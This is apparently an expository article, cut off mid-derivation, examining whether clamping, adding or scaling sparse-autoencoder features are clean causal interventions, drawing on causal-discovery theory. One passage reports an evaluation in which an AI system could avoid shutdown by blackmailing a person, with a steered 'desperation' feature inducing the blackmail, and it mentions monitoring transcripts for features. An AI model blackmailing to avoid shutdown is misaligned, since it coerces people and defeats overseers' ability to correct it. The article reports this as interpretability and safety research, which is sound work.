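# Whether clamping sparse features is a clean causal intervention on model behavior

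## Sparse features, steering, and the question of cause

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by editing the model's internal activity while it runs. It depends on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activity at some layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of the SAE is called a feature, and many features seem to represent a recognizable idea, such as a city or a type of programming error. Researchers set, add to or scale one feature's value, compare the new output with the old, and usually treat the difference as evidence of what that feature does.

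The best-known example is from May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest responses were nearly all to mentions of the bridge, in several languages, and it also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The team then clamped the feature, holding it at a fixed value whatever the input, in this case ten times the highest value recorded on the SAE's training data. When asked "what is your physical form?", the model normally replied that it had none and was an AI model. With the feature clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper.

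Anthropic put the edited model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, unlike a prompt that tells the model to pretend. In its earlier announcement, Anthropic had made the stronger claim that features "causally shape the model's behavior" and are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

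The demonstration leaves no doubt that this edit makes the model write about the bridge, but its implications for the unedited model are less obvious. Claude 3 Sonnet could also mention the bridge when a user asked about sights in San Francisco, and Anthropic's claim implies that the feature helped produce such mentions. But in an ordinary conversation nobody clamps the feature, and its activation never gets near ten times its recorded maximum. Supporting the claim therefore requires an argument that what holds for the edited model also holds for the unedited one.

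### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps an activation vector, the residual stream, which the layers read from and add to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory, because each layer adds information without overwriting what is there. Steering works because a vector that a researcher adds to the stream at one layer remains there for later layers to read.

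The single numbers in that vector rarely mean anything readable. On the hypothesis that Templeton and colleagues start from, a model represents concepts as directions, and packs in more of them than the vector has dimensions by making the directions almost perpendicular. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder assigns each feature *i* a number, the feature activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

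Here x is the activation vector, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. In words, the encoder measures how far x points along wᵢ, shifts the result by a learned amount, and gives the feature a positive number only if something is left over. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and b is a fixed offset. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so the direction the SAE uses to detect a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

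Training balances two penalties, one on the squared size of the reconstruction error and one on the total of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most feature activations to zero, which is why the features are called "sparse". Neither penalty depends on how the model later uses the activation, so an SAE can score well by finding patterns that recur in the residual stream even if later layers don't use them.

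Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third in the reconstruction error. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

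There are three common ways to edit a feature. Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value whatever the input. Additive steering adds a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector. Scaling multiplies the feature's activation by a constant, which does nothing where the feature is inactive. Many experiments use ablation, a special case of clamping that sets the feature's activation to zero or to its average value.

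### Why researchers turned to edits

A feature's label starts from observation. A person, or often another language model, examines the texts that activate the feature most strongly and names the concept they share. For each feature they studied closely, Templeton and colleagues sought to show both that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that changing the feature's activation produces relevant behavior.

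Their code error feature shows the two steps. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so "typo in code" was too narrow a label. These observations showed what the feature responds to, but the team stated that they did not show a corresponding effect on the output. The team then clamped the feature to a high value on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced a false error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

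The second step is needed because a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges this limit of its own examples of activating text, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states the general rule that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change in the model.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of this mismatch in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Google's Gemma-2-9B assigned the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The researchers ranked features with a statistical method based on how feature activations vary with the model's answers. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only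 a quarter as large. The 23rd-ranked feature had apparently been suppressing the answer, which few people would guess from its ranking. The researchers chose this example after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May describes a similar pair from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. On a prompt asking for the color of grass, two features fired on the same token, and both looked like "green" features, judging by the texts that activate them and the words they promote. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red. Suppressing the other had no effect on that prompt, but when the researchers asked for the hex code of green, the number that stands for the color on web pages, the same kind of edit changed the code for green to the code for blue. The label "green" was right for both features but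 did not show that they did different jobs.

Guo and colleagues also prove more generally that, without a further assumption, no amount of correlational data can determine how a model will respond to an edit that pushes its activation outside the combinations of activity that ordinary prompts produce. Editing a single feature can do this. Ordinary prompts only reveal how the output varies along those combinations, so two networks could agree on every observed prompt and still respond to the edit in opposite ways. If a model's weights are open to inspection, a researcher can instead compute the effect of a small edit, or make the edit and observe the result.

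### Barometers and storms

The reasoning here is much older than neural networks, and its standard illustration is the weather. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a fall in air pressure does two things: it lowers the column of mercury in a barometer, and it brings a storm. A causal graph is a diagram of such a situation, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

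mercury ← air pressure → storm

Air pressure affects both the mercury level and the chance of a storm. Low mercury therefore predicts a storm very well (P(storm | mercury low) > P(storm)), although neither causes the other. For someone who already knows the air pressure, the mercury level doesn't improve the prediction.

Suppose someone forces the mercury down by hand. This intervention breaks the arrow from air pressure to mercury, because the hand now fixes the level. The chance of a storm stays the same, whereas it would change if the mercury caused storms. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose notation is standard in the field, writes the unchanged chance as P(storm | do(mercury low)) = P(storm). The "do" marks a value that someone set rather than observed.

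A feature might predict a behavior without contributing to it. For example, text about San Francisco could activate a Golden Gate Bridge feature and also, through some other part of the network, make a mention of the bridge more likely. Steering tries to test for this by changing the feature's activation directly. If the output changes, that suggests the feature contributes to it.

That inference holds only if the push did nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses Anthropic's word, "surgical", but gives it a strict meaning: any change in the effect must come only through the variable the experimenter set. A drug trial fails this test if the drug is useless but patients recover faster because someone gave them a pill. The experimenter controlled who took the drug, and faster recovery followed, but the drug didn't cause it.

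A feature activation is a number that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes after the model has been trained. The model's later layers take the residual stream as input, not this number, so "setting the feature" always means adding some multiple of a decoder direction to the residual stream and running the rest of the network on the result.

### Steering in current research

By 2026 such edits are routine, and how much the causal claim matters depends on what they are used for. Some people only want to control the output. *REINS* (2026) suppresses features during generation to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. As a control, it also sets the same number of randomly chosen features to zero, which helps rule out that any such disturbance would have the same effect. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) clamps features as Templeton and colleagues did and reports that SAEs can beat simpler steering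 methods. If the aim is a model that refuses more often, it hardly matters whether the edit worked through the mechanism the feature's label suggests, provided the side effects are tolerable.

Other work relies on the stronger reading. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out SAE research, the agents add a feature's decoder direction to the model's hidden state and compare the outputs before and after to "directly evaluate the causal effect" of the feature. Anthropic's researchers use steering to audit their own models. In a test scenario where an AI assistant could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing a person, Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognizes that it is being tested and refuses. The May updates describe several features that all seemed to concern desperation, but only one led the model to blackmail when the researchers steered with it. They concluded that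 this feature is causal in desperation-motivated behavior. In the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers also find the features that are active in a worrying transcript and monitor other transcripts for them. Monitoring requires only a dependable correlation, whereas the conclusion about desperation is justified only if the edit was a fair test of that one feature.

Whether the edit was a clean causal intervention depends on three questions, the first of which is what kind of intervention it was. Moving a barometer's mercury by hand completely replaces its usual cause, air pressure. Other interventions only change how a variable responds to its causes, and clumsy ones affect several variables at once. Clamping sounds like the first kind, but scaling leaves the feature's activation dependent on the input, so the three edits may not all belong in the same class.

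A clean intervention would also change only its target. A feature's decoder direction may overlap with those of other features, and a concept may be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining features with similar representations, which suggests that a single feature often captures only part of the concept its label names. The size of the edit also matters, since clamping a feature to ten times its recorded maximum may create activations unlike any the model produces on ordinary text.

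The last question is whether reconstruction error distorts the result. Templeton and colleagues added the error back after changing the feature, so that nothing else in the activation changed (an error-kept edit). A researcher can instead pass only the edited reconstruction to the later layers (a spliced edit), but then the output may shift even if every feature keeps its value, because the error is gone. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, try to separate the effect of changing the feature from the effect of losing the error by comparing interventions that shift the model's output distribution equally far. Keeping the error avoids the problem but leaves in place whatever part of the concept the SAE failed to capture. This is a particular concern with ablation, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the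 model does not use the concept or that the edit did not remove it.

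## Hard, parametric and fat-hand interventions in causal discovery

Causal discovery is the study of how to work out from data and experiments which variables cause which. Its standard experiment is the randomized trial, in which chance alone decides who gets a treatment. Often an experimenter can only influence a variable without fully controlling it, or changes a second variable by accident. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines (2006) define an intervention that fixes a variable and one that only influences it, and work out what each can reveal.

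### Fixing a variable and nudging it

In a causal graph, a variable's parents are its direct causes. If the graph is right, the probability of any combination of values splits into one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable's parents. Take a drug study in which doctors prescribe partly by age:

P(age, treatment, health) = P(age) × P(treatment | age) × P(health | age, treatment)

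Age influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients mixes up the two effects. Now suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug. One term changes:

P(age) × P(treatment | coin) × P(health | age, treatment)

Age no longer appears in the treatment term, because the coin has taken over from the doctors. Eberhardt and Scheines call this a structural intervention. They represent it as an extra variable, I, which is either on or off, and they set these conditions for an intervention on a target X:

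- While I is off, all the variables behave as they would without the experiment.
- I directly causes X, and it directly causes nothing else.
- Nothing in turn causes I.
- While I is on, P(X | I) replaces P(X | parents(X)), and every other term stays as it was.

A parametric intervention meets the same conditions except the last. While it is on, the target's term becomes P(X | parents(X), I = on), so the target still depends on its parents, but in a different way.

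Their example is income, which depends on a person's socioeconomic status (SES) and in turn affects health. An experimenter could assign incomes at random, which would be a structural intervention, but the cost would be enormous, and it would be unethical to assign people too little to live on while withholding their normal income. The experimenter could instead give each subject an extra $10,000 a year:

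P(SES) × P(income | SES, I = on) × P(health | SES, income)

Someone who earned $30,000 now has $40,000, and someone who earned $90,000 has $100,000. Everyone's income has changed, but it still depends on their education and background.

The vocabulary varies a good deal. Structural interventions also go by "hard", "ideal" and, in Pearl's work, "surgical". For Eberhardt and Scheines, "soft" is just another word for parametric, and hard and soft are the two ends of a continuum. One can picture the continuum by moving each person's income part of the way toward $50,000:

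new income = (1 − k) × old income + k × $50,000

The intervention changes nothing at k = 0. As k grows, background affects income less, until at k = 1 everyone has the same income. Eaton and Murphy's *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* describes a statistical model with the same property. In that model, an intervention pushes a variable toward a chosen value, and it becomes a hard intervention as the strength of the push goes to infinity.

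Later authors often use "soft" more widely. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, study interventions that may give a variable new causes. In one of their examples, students seek tutoring if they are motivated, until the school makes tutoring compulsory for students with low grades and closes it to everyone else. This policy replaces motivation with grades as the cause of tutoring, so it is neither structural nor parametric in Eberhardt and Scheines's sense. Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, keep to the narrower meaning, in which the original causes retain some influence.

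The narrower meaning is the useful one for feature steering. Clamping a feature resembles assigning someone an income, and additive steering resembles paying them a bonus, although the arithmetic of the edits complicates both comparisons.

### What each kind can reveal

Hard interventions are especially useful because they rule out explanations based on causes nobody has measured. A coin toss that assigns treatment is unrelated to a patient's age, wealth or genes, so none of these can explain a difference between the two groups. The toss also settles the direction of causation. If the groups differ in health, then treatment affects health, because health could not have influenced the toss.

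A hard intervention also removes evidence of some causal relationships that the experiment might have discovered. If a coin flip determines who gets the drug, the data no longer show that doctors used to prescribe it by age. Eberhardt and Scheines illustrate this with a graph in which A and B both cause C. After a hard intervention on C, the data look as they would if neither A nor B influenced it. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which variables are causes and which are effects may therefore randomize the wrong one and learn little.

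The choice between hard and parametric interventions affects how many experiments are needed to recover a whole causal graph. The following counts assume that no hidden variable influences two of the graph's N variables, and that each experiment has enough data to determine which variables are statistically independent. If each experiment can target only one variable, both kinds of intervention require N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If an experiment can target many variables at once, hard interventions require up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, and parametric interventions require one. For 1,024 variables, that means 1,023 single-target experiments, 11 experiments with simultaneous hard interventions, or one with simultaneous parametric interventions.

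The single experiment works because parametric interventions leave every arrow in place. Suppose education raises income, income affects health, and the experimenter gives the $10,000 to a randomly chosen half of the subjects. The bonus is uncorrelated with education because it was assigned at random. But among people who end up with the same income, those who received the bonus would otherwise have earned less, so they tend to have less education. This combination shows that education is a cause of income. Health, by contrast, correlates with the bonus overall, because the bonus changes income and income affects health. An experimenter can run such tests on many variables in the same experiment. This fails with hard interventions, because fixing two variables at once removes any arrow between them.

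Eberhardt and Scheines warn against concluding that parametric interventions are simply better than hard ones. Parametric interventions require more statistical tests, and more complicated ones, so they need more data. They also leave the target's existing causes in place, which makes them vulnerable to hidden common causes. The paper describes two graphs over three variables in which a hidden cause influences each pair. The graphs differ in a single arrow, yet no parametric intervention on the three variables can tell them apart.

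A parametric intervention can still be informative when there are hidden causes. Suppose an unmeasured factor, such as childhood illness, affects both income and health. Within the group that received the bonus, income and health will still correlate because of that factor, even if income has no effect on health. But the bonus was assigned at random, so it would not correlate with health if income had no effect. A difference in health between people with and without the bonus is good evidence that income affects health, even though the old causes of income still influence it. Eberhardt and Scheines suggest that the independence of the intervention from everything else matters much more than the absence of hidden causes. They conclude that neither hard nor parametric interventions are stronger in any general sense.

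For steering, this means that a soft edit is not necessarily a bad test. A researcher who only wants to know whether a feature affects the output may not need to stop the feature from responding to the prompt.

A hard intervention can even miss a cause that a soft one detects. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, constructs a case in which x affects z through y, and the question is whether x also affects z directly. A hidden variable, v, influences both y and z. In one relevant situation, the direct influence of x lowers the probability of z from 0.80 to 0.65 when v is on, and raises it from 0.80 to 0.90 when v is off. Since v is on 40% of the time, the average is

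0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.80

which is exactly what it would be if x had no direct influence. Hard interventions on x, y and z leave that 40–60 mixture alone, so none of them reveals the direct effect. A soft intervention on y can reveal it. If the experimenter raises the probability of y from 0.80 to 0.85 only where both v and x are on, v becomes slightly more common among the cases where y is on, and the two influences no longer cancel out.

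The numbers have to match exactly for the effect to vanish, and such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. Eberhardt replies that real experiments have limited data, so an approximate match would be enough to hide the effect. The same paper concedes that hard interventions have a practical advantage. An experimenter can fix a variable without knowing anything about its causes, and it is clear what the same intervention would mean in a different system. Soft interventions are often harder to specify. Changing the probability of y in just one set of circumstances is easy to write down, but doing it requires knowing what those circumstances are.

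### The fat hand

Both definitions require an intervention to directly cause only its target. In a footnote, Eberhardt and Scheines mention "fat-hand" interventions, which act on two variables together, and warn that their results don't hold for these in general. Eaton and Murphy describe a fat hand as one that "touches" many variables at once, and in their graphs a fat-hand intervention has arrows into several variables.

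An intervention on one variable will usually change others, and often that is the point of doing it. What makes a hand fat is the route by which the other variables change. Suppose the experimenter pays people $10,000, they spend some of it on better food, and their health improves:

bonus → income → health

This is a clean intervention on income, and the improvement shows something about what income does. Now suppose a nurse delivers the money and treats people's ailments during the visit. The experiment has a second route to health:

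visit → income → health
visit → health

Health improves in both experiments, and no one could tell them apart from the results alone. In the second, however, some or all of the improvement may not be due to income.

In the factored distributions, a clean intervention may change people's health without changing the rule that produces health from its causes, while a fat-hand intervention changes that rule as well.

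| Intervention | Term for income | Term for health |
|---|---|---|
| None | P(income \| SES) | P(health \| SES, income) |
| Hard and clean | P(income \| I) | P(health \| SES, income) |
| Parametric and clean | P(income \| SES, I = on) | P(health \| SES, income) |
| Fat-hand | either of the two above | P(health \| SES, income, I = on) |

A fat-hand intervention can be hard or soft toward its intended target, so completely fixing one variable can still disturb another.

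A little arithmetic shows how far the error can go. Suppose that an outcome Z equals a × X plus the influence of other causes. An experimenter adds d to X and, without meaning to, adds e directly to Z. Then

change in Z = a × d + e

If an intervention affects Z only through X, dividing the change in Z by the change in X gives the true effect of X. A fat-hand intervention also affects Z through other routes, so it can exaggerate an effect, create the appearance of one or hide one. Suppose raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, but the intervention also raises Z by 3 through other routes. Z rises by 5, and the experimenter overestimates the effect of X by a factor of 2.5. If X had no effect, Z would still rise by 3. If X raised Z by 2 but the other routes lowered it by 2, Z wouldn't change.

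Counting the variables that changed is a poor way to judge whether an intervention is clean, because a clean change to an early cause may alter hundreds of later variables through the target. A fat-hand intervention may directly change only one variable besides its target and still give a wrong estimate of the target's effect. A better check is to block the intended route and see whether the outcome still changes. For example, suppose a nurse delivers money to test whether income improves health. If health also improves when the nurse visits without the money, the visit itself affects health.

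James Woodward, a philosopher whose theory defines causes by what interventions on them would change, builds the requirement of a single route into the definition of an intervention. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention I on X, made to learn whether X causes Y, must meet four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that it completely overrides X's previous causes.
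2. I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The second condition rules out the nurse's visit and the placebo effect. The third rules out a subtler mistake. If an experimenter sets a barometer by hand but chooses the setting to match the air pressure, the setting will predict storms only because air pressure determined it.

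The first condition excludes soft interventions, and Eberhardt notes that Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, allows only surgical ones. Woodward is stricter than Eberhardt and Scheines on this point but more lenient on another. They forbid any direct effect on a second variable, whereas Woodward's conditions always concern a particular outcome, Y. If a pill also turns the patient's tongue blue, and tongue color doesn't affect recovery, the pill can still be a clean test of whether the drug aids recovery. Likewise, an edit to a language model could disturb other parts of its activity and still be a fair test for an output that those parts don't affect, though it could be an unfair test for another output.

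All of this assumes that the intervention's targets are known, which is often not the case in molecular biology. Eaton and Murphy used measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells that experimenters had treated with various chemicals. Each chemical had an intended main target but might also have acted on other proteins. Eaton and Murphy therefore added each chemical to the causal graph as an extra variable and inferred from the data which proteins it had arrows to, along with the arrows among the proteins.

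The first test of the method used artificial data from a five-variable network. The intervention forced one variable to "off", and the program had no information about which one. With little data, the program was less certain about the graph than when it was given the target. With enough data, it narrowed down the possible graphs as far as the intervention allowed. This is encouraging, but the network had no hidden common causes, and the intervention acted directly on only one variable.

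When there are hidden causes, not knowing which variables an intervention touched can make it impossible to tell which variable causes which. Jaber and colleagues compare two explanations of the same experiment. In one, X causes Y, a hidden factor influences both, and the intervention touched only X. In the other, Y causes X, there is no hidden factor, and the intervention touched both X and Y. Data from before and after the intervention can fit both explanations equally well, although X has no effect on Y in the second. Knowing that the intervention touched only X rules out the second explanation, because any change in Y must then come from X.

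When steering a feature changes the output, the same two explanations are possible: the feature may have produced the change, or the edit may have reached the output by another route. The researcher knows exactly which vector the edit added to the residual stream, which is more than a biologist usually knows about a chemical, but this doesn't establish that the vector affects only one variable.

### Interventions on minds

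Psychologists face a similar difficulty. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, tries to extend the interventionist account to mental causes. As Eberhardt and Scheines report the argument, nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because nobody can make it independent of its other causes. An experimenter might show someone a news report to make them believe that a bank is about to fail, but whether they believe it depends on what they already think about banks and newspapers. If a belief did stay in place regardless of everything else the person thought and experienced, it would be doubtful whether this was still the same subject.

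According to Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, Campbell concludes that the interventionist account must be amended before it is applied to psychology. Eberhardt and Scheines give this conclusion less weight, treating it as one of several reasons why experimenters resort to parametric interventions, which can still reveal causes.

The first half of Campbell's argument has little force against a language model, since a program can hold a feature's value fixed whatever the prompt. The second half is harder to dismiss, because a network in which one feature no longer responds to anything may behave differently from the network the researcher set out to understand. The problem is more serious the more the rest of the network depends on that response.

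The philosopher Markus Eronen argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020) that psychology's problem is worse than Campbell's argument suggests, because interventions on psychological variables are typically both fat-handed and soft. They change several variables at once and don't fully determine any of them. Suppose a psychologist tests whether negative thoughts cause anxiety by reducing the thoughts and seeing whether anxiety falls. A conversation that makes someone's thoughts less negative may also reassure them or give them hope, and either could reduce anxiety directly.

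Reviews that cite Eronen's paper give examples of the problem. *Psychopathological networks* (2022) describes cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia, which may both restrict a patient's hours of sleep and try to change how the patient thinks. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (2022) covers experiments that tried to make climate change feel nearer or farther away. The researchers' own checks often failed to confirm that they had changed the feeling of distance.

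Eronen (2018) made an earlier version of the argument, writing that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. That claim was too strong, since Eaton and Murphy had already published a method for interventions with several unknown targets. The 2020 paper claims only that nobody knows how much such interventions can reveal. Even so, the existing methods may not help psychologists much. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, points out that causal discovery algorithms need either substantial prior knowledge of the causal structure or strong assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, and that psychology can justify neither.

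The 2024 paper also discusses "impaired concentration", a standard psychiatric symptom that researchers often treat as a single variable. Patients use the phrase for at least three experiences: their mind goes blank, unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or they drift off topic. Eronen argues that these have different causes and effects and that a causal model should represent each one separately. If so, an experimenter who tries to change only impaired concentration has no single variable to target, however careful the intervention.

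## What clamping, adding and scaling do to the network's activations

Clamping, adding and scaling all add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. They differ in the size of that multiple and in how it depends on the prompt, and this dependence determines whether an edit is hard or parametric.

### Deriving the edits

On a given token, let x be the activation vector, f the chosen feature's activation, d its decoder direction and e the reconstruction error. Let r be the rest of the reconstruction, meaning the fixed offset plus the contributions of all the other features. Then

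x = r + fd + e

The equation is exact even for a poor SAE, because e is by definition whatever the reconstruction missed. Clamping the feature to a value c changes one term:

x′ = r + cd + e

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error-kept clamp:

x′ = x + (c − f)d

The error cancels. It is still inside x, at its old value, but nobody has to calculate it to make the edit.

Templeton and colleagues describe the same edit in words. They "clamp the activity of a specific feature in the SAE to a specific value" but "leave the error term unchanged". The value c can be negative, even though the encoder never outputs negative values.

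Scaling replaces f with mf, and the same subtraction gives

x′ = x + (m − 1)fd

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for models that control robots. A multiplier between 0 and 1 weakens the feature, and a multiplier above 1 strengthens it in proportion to its current activation.

Additive steering needs no derivation:

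x′ = x + ad

Adding doesn't need the encoder either, because the amount a is the same whatever the feature's activation. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to make models follow instructions such as "Translate the sentence to French". It adds 15 decoder directions at once, each multiplied by its feature's average activation on examples that contain the instruction.

One line covers all three edits, if f′ is the feature's new value in the sum:

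f′ = mf + a

A clamp has m = 0 and a = c, an addition has m = 1, and scaling has a = 0. The earlier example of moving everyone's income part of the way toward $50,000 has the same form, with m = 1 − k and a = k × $50,000. On the continuum from soft to hard that it illustrated, clamping is at the hard end, as is ablation, which is both a clamp to zero and a scaling by zero. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write ablation in Pearl's notation as do(f = 0) and note that this amounts to subtracting fd from the residual stream.

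*The Anatomy of Alignment*, by Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), describes a variant of addition that keeps a feature's activation from falling below zero. If f is 2 and the researcher adds −3, the change is limited to −2d, whereas plain addition subtracts the full 3d. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes a variant of clamping that takes its values from a second sentence. For each feature in a chosen group, the edit adds (g − f)d, where g is the feature's activation on the second sentence. Each feature is therefore set to a value it takes on real text, though the resulting combination of values may never occur naturally.

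Some researchers leave the error out. In the procedure of *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the SAE decodes the edited features and passes the result to the next part of the model, and adding the error back is optional. Without it, the later layers receive r + cd. Since r = x − fd − e, this spliced clamp is

x′ = x − e + (c − f)d

Here the error e does not cancel, so the edit deletes e as well as moving the feature. Deleting e can do great damage on its own. Jin and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of the robot model OpenVLA from 68% to almost zero at three of the four layers they tried.

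A researcher can remove the shared change by comparing the spliced clamp with an unedited splice, x − e. The two differ by exactly (c − f)d, as in the error-kept case. But this comparison measures the feature's effect in a network that runs on reconstructions, and the original network may respond differently to the same edit.

### When clamping and adding are the same

Published descriptions do not always make clear which edit the researchers used. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, describes its method as "adding a constant in the direction of that feature". It refers readers to the earlier paper for details, and the method there is a clamp. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also classifies the bias study as clamping.

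The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because clamping a feature to c and adding c to it are the same edit wherever the feature is inactive. A clamp adds (c − f)d, which is the constant cd when f is zero. Few features are active at once, so even in the smallest of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, the average feature was inactive on more than 99.9% of tokens.

Clamping and adding differ on the few tokens where the feature is active, which are the important ones for a researcher who wants to know what the feature normally does. They also differ at a setting of zero, where adding changes nothing but clamping ablates the feature. When Anthropic compares bias scores at settings of 0 and 5, the baseline is therefore the unedited model if Anthropic added the feature, but a model with the feature ablated if it clamped it.

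### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and an SAE with two features:

d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Both directions have length one, and their overlap, the dot product d₁ · d₂, is 0.6. Suppose the encoder uses these same directions to detect the features, and all offsets are zero. For the activation x = (2, 1), the feature activations are

f₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
f₂ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

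The reconstruction is 2d₁ + 2d₂ = (3.2, 1.6), so the error is (−1.2, −0.6). This SAE reconstructs the input poorly because it counts the overlap between its two directions twice. A trained SAE does better, but the algebra is the same.

Clamping f₁ to 5 adds (5 − 2)d₁ = 3d₁ to the activation. Adding 3 to f₁ also adds 3d₁, as does scaling f₁ by 2.5, since (2.5 − 1) × 2 = 3. All three edits give the activation (5, 1). Encoding this new activation gives f₁ = 5, as intended, but f₂ rises from 2 to 5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8.

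The spliced clamp also removes the error, so it gives (2, 1) − (−1.2, −0.6) + (3, 0) = (6.2, 1.6). The encoder then computes f₁ as 6.2, although the researcher set it to 5.

The three edits no longer give the same result on a second input, x = (−0.5, 1). The encoder's raw value for the first feature is −0.5, which the ReLU sets to 0, and the second feature's activation is 0.5. Clamping f₁ to 5 now adds 5d₁ and gives (4.5, 1), for which the encoder computes f₁ = 4.5. Adding 3d₁ gives (2.5, 1). Scaling f₁ by 2.5 changes nothing because f₁ is zero.

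| Edit to feature 1 | (2, 1) becomes | Encoder then reads f₁, f₂ | (−0.5, 1) becomes | Encoder then reads f₁, f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2, 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 0, 0.5 |
| Error-kept clamp to 5 | (5, 1) | 5, 3.8 | (4.5, 1) | 4.5, 3.5 |
| Add 3 | (5, 1) | 5, 3.8 | (2.5, 1) | 2.5, 2.3 |
| Scale by 2.5 | (5, 1) | 5, 3.8 | (−0.5, 1) | 0, 0.5 |
| Spliced clamp to 5 | (6.2, 1.6) | 6.2, 5 | (5.3, 0.4) | 5.3, 3.5 |

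The network itself never calculates these second readings. They are a way of checking what the edited activation looks like from the SAE's side.

On a single token where the feature is active, the error-kept edits differ only in size, and a suitable choice of c, a or m makes them identical, so the network's activations on that token can't be used to tell whether the researcher clamped, added or scaled. Whether an edit is hard or parametric depends on how it treats different inputs. A clamp removes the differences in f₁ between tokens, an addition preserves them, and scaling up enlarges them. For example, on a token where f₁ is 4, the clamp to 5 adds 1, the addition adds 3 and the scaling adds 6. Where f₁ is 6, the same clamp subtracts 1.

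### What a clamp holds fixed

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a neural network as a structural causal model, a list of equations that each calculate one variable from its causes. Setting a neuron to zero is then a hard intervention, because it replaces the neuron's equation with a constant. Replacing a group of neurons' calculation with an affine map (multiply, then add) is a soft intervention, because the result still depends on the input.

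The equation x = r + fd + e lets us add an SAE feature to the network as a variable, although it is not one of the network's own. In this expanded network, the earlier layers produce x, the SAE calculates the feature activations and the error from x, and the terms add up to x again before the later layers receive it. These extra steps change nothing unless someone edits one of the terms. The error-kept clamp is a hard and clean intervention on the expanded network because it replaces the equation for f with f = c and leaves the equations for the error and every other feature alone.

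The original network contains no such detour, and its later layers receive only x′. One can therefore ask what a clamp does to a quantity that is defined on x itself, such as its projection onto the decoder direction, x · d. The projection measures how far the activation points along d. If d has length one, then after an error-kept clamp

x′ · d = c + r · d + e · d

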